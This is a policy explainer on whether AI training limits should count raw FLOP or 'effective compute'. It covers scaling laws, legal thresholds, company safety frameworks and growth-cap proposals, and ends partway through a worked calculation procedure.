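# Capping effective compute instead of raw FLOP: proposals, measures and objections

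## What effective compute is and how it differs from raw training compute

An effective-compute cap is a proposed limit on the training of AI models. An ordinary compute cap would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. An effective-compute cap would adjust that number for how productively the developer's methods use those operations, so better algorithms or data would also count toward the limit.

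Proposals to limit computing power, or "compute", are of interest largely because compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and outsiders can detect, count and withhold them. But methods improve several-fold a year, by the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), so a given amount of compute produces more capability each year. A fixed limit on the number of operations therefore allows more capable models over time.

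In late 2026, people at the leading AI companies debated which measure to use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt shared limits based partly on how well their models predict text (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks with the company's own data and a list of drawbacks (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Both were looking for a way to achieve what the field calls pacing, which means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI systems of a given capability.

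### Training runs and FLOP

A language model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a pattern called its architecture. In a training run, computers feed the model data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. Each arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run. For language models, a standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

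FLOP in this sense is a quantity of work, and people often confuse it with a chip's speed, which is FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 530,000 A100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in a week.

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed within it. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the disclosure covers all stages of training.

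Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then consists chiefly of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, an article by the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. Counting post-training therefore made little difference, and Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out. That advice is now outdated, because Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training, a form of post-training, was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

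### Pretraining loss

Developers track pretraining with a single number, the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error on one token depends on the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes it as −log₂ p, a quantity in bits. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 has an error of zero, and the error grows as the probability shrinks. Over a text of T tokens:

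L = (1/T) × the sum of −log₂ p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

Take a text of two tokens, and two models:

- Model 1 gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, so L = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 bits.
- Model 2 gives them 1/2 and 1/2, so L = (1 + 1)/2 = 1 bit.

Model 2 is the better predictor. Many papers report perplexity instead of the loss L. When L is in bits, perplexity is 2 raised to the power of L, which is about 2.8 for Model 1 and exactly 2 for Model 2. Log-perplexity is the same as loss, apart from the base of the logarithm.

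The measurement is meaningful only if every model is tested on the same text and none of them saw that text in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, explains that OpenAI's published series covers 13 models on a fixed held-out dataset drawn from the company's own codebase. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Small differences in these figures correspond to large differences in compute.

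### Scaling laws

If a developer trains a series of models of increasing size by one unchanging recipe, the losses fall along a smooth curve. Researchers call the fitted curve a scaling law, and its simplest form is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

- L is the loss.
- C is training compute, in FLOP.
- E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability that would remain in the text however large the model became.
- A is a constant that sets how far above E the curve lies.
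- a is the exponent, which sets how quickly extra compute closes the gap between L and E.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) starts from a longer version, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with separate terms for the errors from having too few parameters (N) and too little data (D). It reduces to the short form when the developer splits each compute budget optimally between parameters and data.

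Suppose that a is 0.1 (a round number for illustration). Ten times the compute then shrinks the gap above E by about a fifth, and halving the gap takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times the compute. Because lowering the loss through compute alone takes such large increases, a better recipe can be equivalent to many times more compute.

### Effective compute

Effective compute puts that worth into FLOP. Heim and Koessler describe it as the training compute a developer would have needed to match a model's performance had algorithms not improved. With a scaling law for some older reference recipe in hand, the conversion is short. Say that the reference recipe, with a = 0.1, reaches a loss 0.40 above E at 10^24 FLOP, and that a new recipe with the same compute gets to 0.35 above E. For the old recipe to get there it would need (0.40/0.35)^10, or about 3.8, times as much compute. The new model's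 effective compute is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, though its developer physically spent only 10^24. The ratio of the two is the efficiency multiplier:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models effective compute as training compute multiplied by an "algorithmic multiplier". A cap on raw compute limits only training compute, while a cap on effective compute limits the product, so the number of physical operations a developer may use falls as its multiplier rises.

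The concept predates large language models. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. A 2019 system that just matched AlexNet therefore had an efficiency multiplier of 44 relative to the 2012 recipe. Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's result as a forerunner of their own method.

The multiplier combines the effects of everything that has changed since the reference recipe. To measure the contribution of one improvement, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, calculate it by dividing the training compute of a baseline model by that of a more efficient model that performs equally well. Their largest example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. On English-to-French translation,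 the best earlier model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, a gain of more than 20-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain more carefully as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. This lets the gain differ between small and large runs, which a single number would not show.

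An effective-compute figure is relative to both a reference training recipe and a measure of performance. Heim and Koessler give the example "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". The same model could get a quite different figure if performance were measured by an exam score instead of loss.

### Four ways to gain capability without more training FLOP

Better algorithms are the most obvious way to raise effective compute without using more raw compute. DeepSeekMoE, a model with 16 billion parameters, performed comparably to Meta's LLaMA2 7B with 40% of the compute, according to its developers. It uses a "mixture of experts" architecture, which activates only a small part of the network for each token. Sanderson and colleagues cite the 40% figure, and their formula converts it to a compute-equivalent gain of 1/0.4, or 2.5. A better rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters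 and data also counts as an algorithmic improvement. Ho and colleagues calculate that one such rule, from 2022, cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

Data is another. A developer who discards poor pages and trains on textbook-quality text can reach the same performance with a much smaller dataset. The text can also come from another model, or the developer can train a small "student" model to imitate the internal outputs of a large "teacher", a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, Epoch AI reports. (Here the saving is partly a matter of bookkeeping, since somebody had to train the teacher.)

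Post-training has produced some of the biggest jumps in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Post-training sometimes uses few FLOP. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training of o1, the model before o3, took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a benchmark of hard science questions and o1 scored 77%, though some of the gain came from letting o1 think longer before answering.

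A count of training FLOP leaves out inference-time computation, the work a finished model does while in use, such as thinking for longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limits on how much compute AI agents could use on a task changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI shows that o3, with the same training, does markedly better with tools than without them.

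How much of this an effective-compute cap would catch depends on how effective compute is measured. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data only insofar as they affect pretraining. As Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Having a model reason step by step does not lower it either. A measure based on benchmark scores could in principle reflect all of these gains, but it would also reflect any flaws in the benchmarks.

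### Ceilings, growth caps and triggers

Proposals also differ in how the limit can rise. A fixed ceiling forbids any training run above a set level until somebody changes the rule. Pachocki's "common limits" are a sequence of such ceilings. In Kaplan's description, developers would commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. A cap on annual growth lets the permitted level rise on a schedule. If the level started at 10^26 FLOP and could double each year, it would reach 8 × 10^26 after three years.

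A fixed ceiling on raw FLOP can act much like a cap on the growth of effective compute. The efficiency multiplier keeps rising, so the effective compute allowed under the ceiling grows at the pace of research. A fixed ceiling on effective compute would stay constant, at least when measured in effective compute.

A trigger imposes requirements on a model without forbidding it. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer may train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The revoked US order worked similarly at 10^26. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny. They argue that the cruder a measure is as a proxy for risk, the less burdensome and less final the requirements attached to it should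 be. By that reasoning, a cap needs a much better measure than a trigger does, because a badly placed cap blocks a harmless model or lets a dangerous one through, while a mistaken trigger makes a developer run some evaluations it could have skipped.

No available measure is obviously good enough. Raw compute is simple to estimate before a run begins and can be verified from outside, but it does not account for efficiency. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), discussing OpenAI's proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds a measure of pretraining alone highly useful but complains that it is "missing at least half the picture". The disagreement is over which quantity a limit should apply to: raw compute, effective compute, pretraining loss, a capability score from benchmarks, or the resources that developers put into research.

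## The case for capping raw training compute and revising the number

The simplest response to improving algorithms is to keep the limit in physical FLOP and revise the number from time to time. Heim and Koessler argue in detail for regulating by raw compute. They were writing about thresholds that trigger duties, but most of the advantages they see in the measure would apply equally to a cap.

### Why physical FLOP is convenient to regulate

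Raw compute is a count of operations. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or infer it from which chips ran and for how long. Neither method requires judging what the model can do.

Developers also estimate a training run's compute before it starts, because a leading run takes tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A cap depends on this estimate, which lets a regulator refuse a run before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who knows the total in advance can put precautions in place before training begins, such as better security against theft of the model.

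Outsiders can check the count too. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much computation a customer used, so it can confirm the customer's figure without seeing the model's architecture or training data. Checking a model's capabilities requires much more access. Heim and Koessler suggest that hardware records could support commitments between rival companies or states.

Dodging the limit is costly as well. With a given recipe, less compute means a weaker model, so a developer who ducks under the line gives up some of the capability that the line was there to control. A test score is easier to fake, because a developer can adjust a model to do badly on one benchmark while it stays good at the underlying work. Better algorithms do let a developer achieve more with less, but Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress and not as circumvention. (For a cap, that distinction matters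 little, since the model is equally capable whatever its developer intended.)

Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, defends thresholds on much the same grounds and adds that nobody can train a leading model without a lot of compute.

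These advantages make compute practical, but they don't make it a good measure of danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it because better proxies are harder to measure.

### Objections to effective compute

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute as an alternative but recommend that regulators not use it for now. Their main objection is that effective compute is defined relative to a chosen measure of performance, so it tracks risk only as well as that measure does. If the measure is a benchmark, effective compute has the benchmark's faults. If it is loss, they think effective compute tracks risk about as well as raw compute does, but makes that similarity harder to see.

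The point about loss seems too strong. Within one recipe, loss and raw compute do carry the same information, but a better recipe lowers the loss without adding any FLOP. Heim and Koessler's own ranking of the metrics, which they describe as a first pass, puts effective compute slightly ahead as a guide to risk:

| Feature | Training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |
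| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium |
| Measurable before training | Yes | No |
| Verifiable by outsiders | High | Medium |
| How often it needs updating | Medium | Low to medium |

Their practical objections are harder to answer. Researchers had not agreed on which performance measure to use, or at what stage of a model's development to apply it. Fine-tuning can raise a model's score for very little compute, so its effective compute may be much higher a few months after pretraining. The figure would also depend on whether the prompt may include worked examples and whether the model may reason step by step, and somebody would have to decide both.

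A regulator would also have to wait for the effective compute figure, because forecasts of performance are unreliable. Checking it might require access to proprietary information, and publishing it next to the raw FLOP would show competitors how far a company's algorithms had advanced.

Even so, Heim and Koessler call effective compute "a highly promising metric". They think a standardized version could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. They also think companies, which have the necessary data, can already use effective compute internally to decide when to run safety tests.

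### Thresholds in current law

Existing laws use raw FLOP counts to trigger duties, not to cap training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may then argue that the model poses no such risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's essay. Developers of models above that threshold have safety obligations.

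Lawmakers have also disagreed about what to count. The EU includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run. There was no agreed standard when the article appeared. California's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, had a separate rule for later training, under which a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have become a new covered model. Even a raw count involves some judgement, though much less than effective compute does.

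### Revising the number

Heim and Koessler expect any threshold to need updating and describe two ways to do it. A law can set a fixed number and let a regulator change it, or it can define the number by a formula, such as one-tenth of the largest training run to date. The EU's AI Act takes the first approach, requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The revoked US order gave the same job to the Secretary of Commerce, and Heim and Koessler thought the Secretary should review the number at least every couple of months.

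A raw limit that falls as algorithms improve is close to an effective-compute cap. Suppose that a regulator wants to hold effective compute at a ceiling E, and that the efficiency multiplier at time t is m(t). The matching raw limit is

R(t) = E / m(t)

A regulator who lowers R to keep up with better methods is, in effect, estimating m. Suppose E is 10^26, efficiency triples each year (a round number for illustration), and the regulator acts every two years. Just before the first revision, developers who obey the raw limit of 10^26 can reach 9 × 10^26 in effective compute. The regulator then cuts the raw limit to about 1.1 × 10^25, which brings the effective allowance back to 10^26, but the allowance starts to climb again as methods improve. The regulator applies the same conversion factor as an effective-compute cap would, but late, in steps, and only if the regulator chooses to act.

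The revised raw-compute limit applies one conversion factor to the whole industry, while an effective-compute cap would use each developer's own. Under the raw limit, a developer whose methods are twice as efficient as the regulator assumed gets twice the intended effective compute, which gives it a good reason to keep those methods secret. But every developer knows exactly how much compute it may use, and the regulator needs only a rough estimate of the industry's progress.

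Discretion also lets regulators raise the threshold. They may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself, so that a given capability poses less risk. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the pace of algorithmic progress as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall.

Another reason to raise the threshold is that it will affect a growing number of developers. As algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, more companies can train models worth regulating, and more can afford to cross any given threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or increase the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler acknowledge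 that raising it to save work would mean accepting more risk.

This argument is already going on in US politics. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish covered in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress.

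David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower figure. In October he wrote that a draft bill with a 10^25 FLOP threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later added that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The 2024 cost estimate gives his worry about startups some support, since many can spend $7 million on compute. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later makes his figure for leading models look doubtful for at least one company.

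### Epoch AI's three issues

Revising a single number works best if a FLOP adds about as much capability in one training run as in another run of the same date. Epoch AI gives three reasons to doubt that compute tracks capability this closely.

Different kinds of training have very different returns. Epoch AI believes that GPT-4o's performance would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the small amount of compute behind o1's reasoning training on more pretraining instead. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining had. Two models with the same total FLOP can therefore differ greatly in performance, depending on how their developers divided it between kinds of training.

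Much of the relevant compute also never enters the count. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, but a typical rule counts only the smaller model's training. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text from GPT-4o, and generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Developers also train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and current rules leave out that compute. A broader definition would include some of this compute but raise awkward accounting questions, such as whether ten models distilled from one larger model should each count the larger model's full compute or a tenth of it.

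The third criticism is that raw FLOP doesn't account for improvements made after training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes the underlying Claude model a much better programmer by connecting it to tools and databases, with no additional training. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to effective compute if the performance measure is pretraining loss.

Epoch AI says in a note that if better pretraining algorithms were the only change, policymakers could deal with it by periodically updating the threshold. But it considers simple updates "likely insufficient" because the whole training process is changing and nobody has a good account of how much each kind of compute adds to capability.

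Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this problem. They cited estimates that post-training improvements were equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for future improvements. But they expected that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling, and that assumption is much less safe now that there are reasoning models.

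### Leading models below 10^26

Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many considerably less, quantified the worry about efficiency. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and a cap at that level would not have affected them. Anthropic had expected to use more compute. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future ones would be "much bigger" (quoted in Willison, 2025). However, Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN's forum post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26.

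Kaplan also forecasts that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer that put no limit on its internal research could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, 机器之心 reports. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. On this view, the total compute for one training run has become a poor guide to what the model can do.

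The disclosure also weakens the argument from verification. backslashN calls it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a developer who needs fewer chips can use an unmonitored cluster. About 1,000 A100s running at full theoretical speed could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. Real runs are slower and would need more chips, but that is still a small installation by industry standards. Each time a regulator lowers the limit to keep up with better algorithms, there are more places where a developer could break it unnoticed.

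Defenders of thresholds reply that they intended FLOP only as a first filter, not as the final measure of how dangerous a model is. Evaluations of the models above the threshold then determine what happens next. Epoch AI accepts that compute still has advantages in this role, including that the figures are comparable across companies.

This reply is good as long as the threshold is low enough to catch the leading models, and 10^26 FLOP no longer is. According to IT之家, McCandlish says that relying on that figure left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. He also wants regulators to consider capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research.

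A cap cannot rely on the same defence, because it blocks a model before anyone can evaluate it. Heim and Koessler hold that, all else equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. A ban on larger runs is about as strict as a requirement can be, so by their reasoning a cap should sit above the level that triggers reporting and testing. If Kaplan is right, a developer could keep advancing the frontier without ever reaching a cap of 10^26 FLOP or more. A regulator could instead set the cap low enough to restrain the most efficient developer, but it would also stop less efficient developers from training models weaker than those already on the market.

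## The case for an allowance in effective compute

An allowance in effective compute would limit what training achieves instead of how many operations it uses. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP using the reference recipe, and a rival matches it with 2 × 10^25 FLOP using methods that are five times as efficient. A raw cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would block the first model and permit the second, although the two perform equally well. Both have an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, so a cap on effective compute would treat them alike.

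The main argument for capping effective compute is that developers could no longer get a better model by substituting efficiency for FLOP. Under a raw FLOP cap, a developer who wants a better model turns to improving algorithms and data, which the cap leaves out, and doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling the permitted FLOP. Under an effective-compute cap, doubling efficiency halves the FLOP the developer may use, so the best permitted model is no better than before. Efficiency would still save money, since a developer with an efficiency multiplier of ten could reach the same allowance for about a tenth of the cost.

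The allowance in physical FLOP would also fall automatically as methods improved, whereas a regulator who revises a raw limit is always somewhat behind. The lag could become serious if AI takes over AI research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a very speculative median guess of roughly a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year after full automation, at a company going as fast as it can. Most of that would have to come from better methods, since nobody can buy a million times as many chips in a year. At a steady pace, a millionfold gain in a year is tenfold every two months, so a regulator who revised the raw limit that often would still let effective compute reach ten times the intended level before each revision.

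Heim and Koessler expected other measures to become more relevant as training compute became a worse proxy for risk. Kaplan's disclosure about models below 10^26 FLOP suggests that this is already happening. But an effective-compute cap, unlike a raw cap, works only if somebody can measure each developer's multiplier.

No government or laboratory appears to have adopted an effective-compute cap. The nearest precedents are company safety frameworks, which used multiples of effective compute to schedule tests, and a 2023 forum post that proposed a worldwide limit on the growth of training runs.

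### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

An AI company's safety framework describes how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Thorough tests are slow, so the company needs a rule for how much a model may improve between rounds of testing.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also aimed for a 6x safety buffer, so the tests should raise an alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of real concern. If a model only just avoided the alarm, its effective compute could grow by at most 4x before the next test, which would leave a factor of 1.5 to spare. The 4x rule only set when to test, but Anthropic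 also committed to pause training if a test raised the alarm and the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set. It had a separate rule requiring tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later with a shorter interval. OpenAI would test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after "a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework did not define effective compute. Listing breakthroughs separately would be a sensible precaution if OpenAI doubted that its measure would detect all of them. Otherwise it looks redundant, because a big enough breakthrough would more than double effective compute anyway. OpenAI also worried about efficiency gains themselves.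 One of its examples of a "critical" risk was a model that could find and validate a twofold improvement in compute efficiency on its own.

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, had the longest interval between tests. Google aimed to test after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It described effective compute as a single metric that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Google roughly estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. (Scaling parameters and data equally would give about the same figure, since the square root of 6 is 2.45.) Google's buffer was also 6x, so it left no margin beyond the testing interval.

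The three multiples may not have been comparable, because each company could choose its own reference recipe and measure of performance. A 4x jump at Anthropic might have been 3x or 6x by Google's method.

All three companies have since replaced these rules. The newer ones are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

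| Company | Early rule | Newer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test after every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | Publish a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis on releasing a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Test after any increase above 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Test any deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold existing safeguards don't address |
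| Google | Test after every 6x, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Test before a new frontier model's first external release, and again if a later version is materially more capable |

Anthropic loosened its rule before removing it. In October 2024 it kept the 4x trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months, because teams had been running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also dropped the fixed 6x buffer, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set a precise size. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The 4x trigger is absent from the July 2026 version, and Anthropic gives no specific reason for its removal in the change log.

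OpenAI gives no reason in its change log for dropping the 2x trigger either. The likeliest explanation seems to be that a trigger that depends on pretraining would miss many of the improvements that come from advances in reasoning. OpenAI does not make this connection itself, but it says in the introduction to the same document that it can release better models more often because these advances unlock capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". The explanation would also fit Google's new practice of checking for a material change in capability after a post-training run, using factors including the model's size, origins and benchmark scores.

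OpenAI's rules still use raw compute because the law requires it. The company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework covers models above the legal FLOP thresholds, then sorts risks into tiers by what a model can do. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on those thresholds, is still the foundation of its approach.

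Anthropic still uses effective compute, but to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its example of normal progress is a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x, for a 9x "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of about 81x. If Anthropic saw or expected such a doubling, and AI-automated research was a plausible cause, it would treat its threshold for automated research as crossed.

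The companies' move away from these triggers is only weak evidence against a cap. A company that tests every important release does not need a multiple of effective compute to decide when to test, but a cap needs a number. Still, these companies had better data on effective compute than any regulator would have, and they ended up relying on direct judgements of capability.

### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

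The idea of limiting growth in effective compute goes back at least to March 2023, when Nardo (2023) proposed in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* that humanity limit the growth of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit would rise by 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58), doubling every 18 months and increasing a hundredfold every decade. Training runs were growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year at the time, so the target would have spread ten years' growth over 25.

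Nardo modelled the proposal on the 2°C climate target, which gave people a common goal even when they disagreed about how to reach it. For the same reason, the post recommends no particular policy and offers no particular justification. The limit starts from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, roughly the size of the largest runs at the time, so for any year y it is

limit(y) = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (y − 2022)) FLOP

This gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 2026, 10^25 for 2027 and 10^26 for 2032. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would not have been permitted until March 2029. Nardo chose a starting date in the past because, if the curve started on the day of the agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit could get one by delaying the negotiations.

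Nardo suggests applying the formula to an "effective training footprint" rather than to raw compute. A model's footprint includes the FLOP used to train any pretrained model that the developer started from. If a major algorithmic innovation reduces the FLOP needed for a particular score by some factor, the footprint of every model trained with it is multiplied by that factor. This adjustment is the same as the efficiency multiplier, except that it applies only to major innovations and would miss an accumulation of small ones. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* doesn't explain how to measure the factor, and Nardo left the footprint out of the target's official wording so that others could replace it with a different measure.

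A limit that grows by 58% a year has very different effects depending on whether it applies to raw or effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, a raw limit would let effective compute grow about 4.8-fold a year (1.58 × 3), while a limit on effective compute would require physical compute to fall by almost half each year (1.58/3 ≈ 0.53). Nardo reassures readers that the target rises faster than hardware improves (under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), but this comparison makes sense only for a raw limit.

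Several commenters on the post worried about unused hardware. One argued that the limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, because otherwise there would always be a large "compute overhang", and somebody could use the spare chips to rush ahead of everyone else. Another was willing to accept an overhang, arguing that stopping defectors might be easier than making very powerful AI safe at short notice. A limit on the footprint would make the overhang much worse, because the permitted physical compute would fall while chips kept improving.

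Others objected to the shape of the curve. One commenter thought that few would accept a limit below GPT-4, because everyone except OpenAI would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029. Another pointed out that climate targets don't include a fixed temperature rise per decade, and preferred a moratorium until researchers understood AI systems better. Pachocki's ceilings, which developers would cross only after reaching safety milestones, are closer to that proposal than to Nardo's curve.

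### Adjusting the limit as economists adjust for inflation

In the most useful exchange under Nardo's post, a commenter suggested letting average performance on a basket of leading benchmarks rise by no more than a set percentage each year. This would account for faster algorithms and fine-tuning as well as FLOP. Someone replied that the basket could measure algorithmic improvement "in the same way economists measure inflation". Regulators would still limit training compute and would use the basket only to adjust that limit.

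Economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed set of goods. A regulator could similarly track the FLOP needed to reach a fixed set of benchmark scores. If scores that took 10^25 FLOP last year take 4 × 10^24 this year, the FLOP needed has fallen by 60%, and an allowance of 10^25 FLOP now provides 2.5 times as much effective compute. The regulator would therefore cut the allowance to 4 × 10^24 FLOP to keep the effective compute it provides constant.

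An indexed cap is a compromise between a raw cap and an effective-compute cap. Developers would still get their allowance in physical FLOP, but a published index would determine revisions to it, so they would no longer depend on a regulator's willingness to act. However, the index would apply one conversion factor to the whole industry. To reflect each developer's own methods, the regulator would have to calculate a separate index for each one, which would make it an effective-compute cap.

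The commenter who suggested the basket soon noticed that developers could move into problem areas it didn't cover. The proposed remedy was to test existing large language models on each new area, take their score as the starting level, and let it rise at the same percentage rate as the rest of the basket. This would stop a specialized model from leaping ahead of the general ones, but the regulator would have to notice each new area in time.

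### Calculating effective compute

The companies' frameworks mention the ingredients of the calculation, such as test-set loss and scaling laws, but not the steps. If the measure of performance is loss, they follow from the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−a):

1. Freeze a reference recipe. This includes the architecture, the training data, the method of adjusting the parameters, and the rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Set aside a test text that no model will train on.
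2. Train the recipe at several sizes to produce a reference model family. The curve has three unknowns, so it takes at least three models to fit it and more to check the fit.
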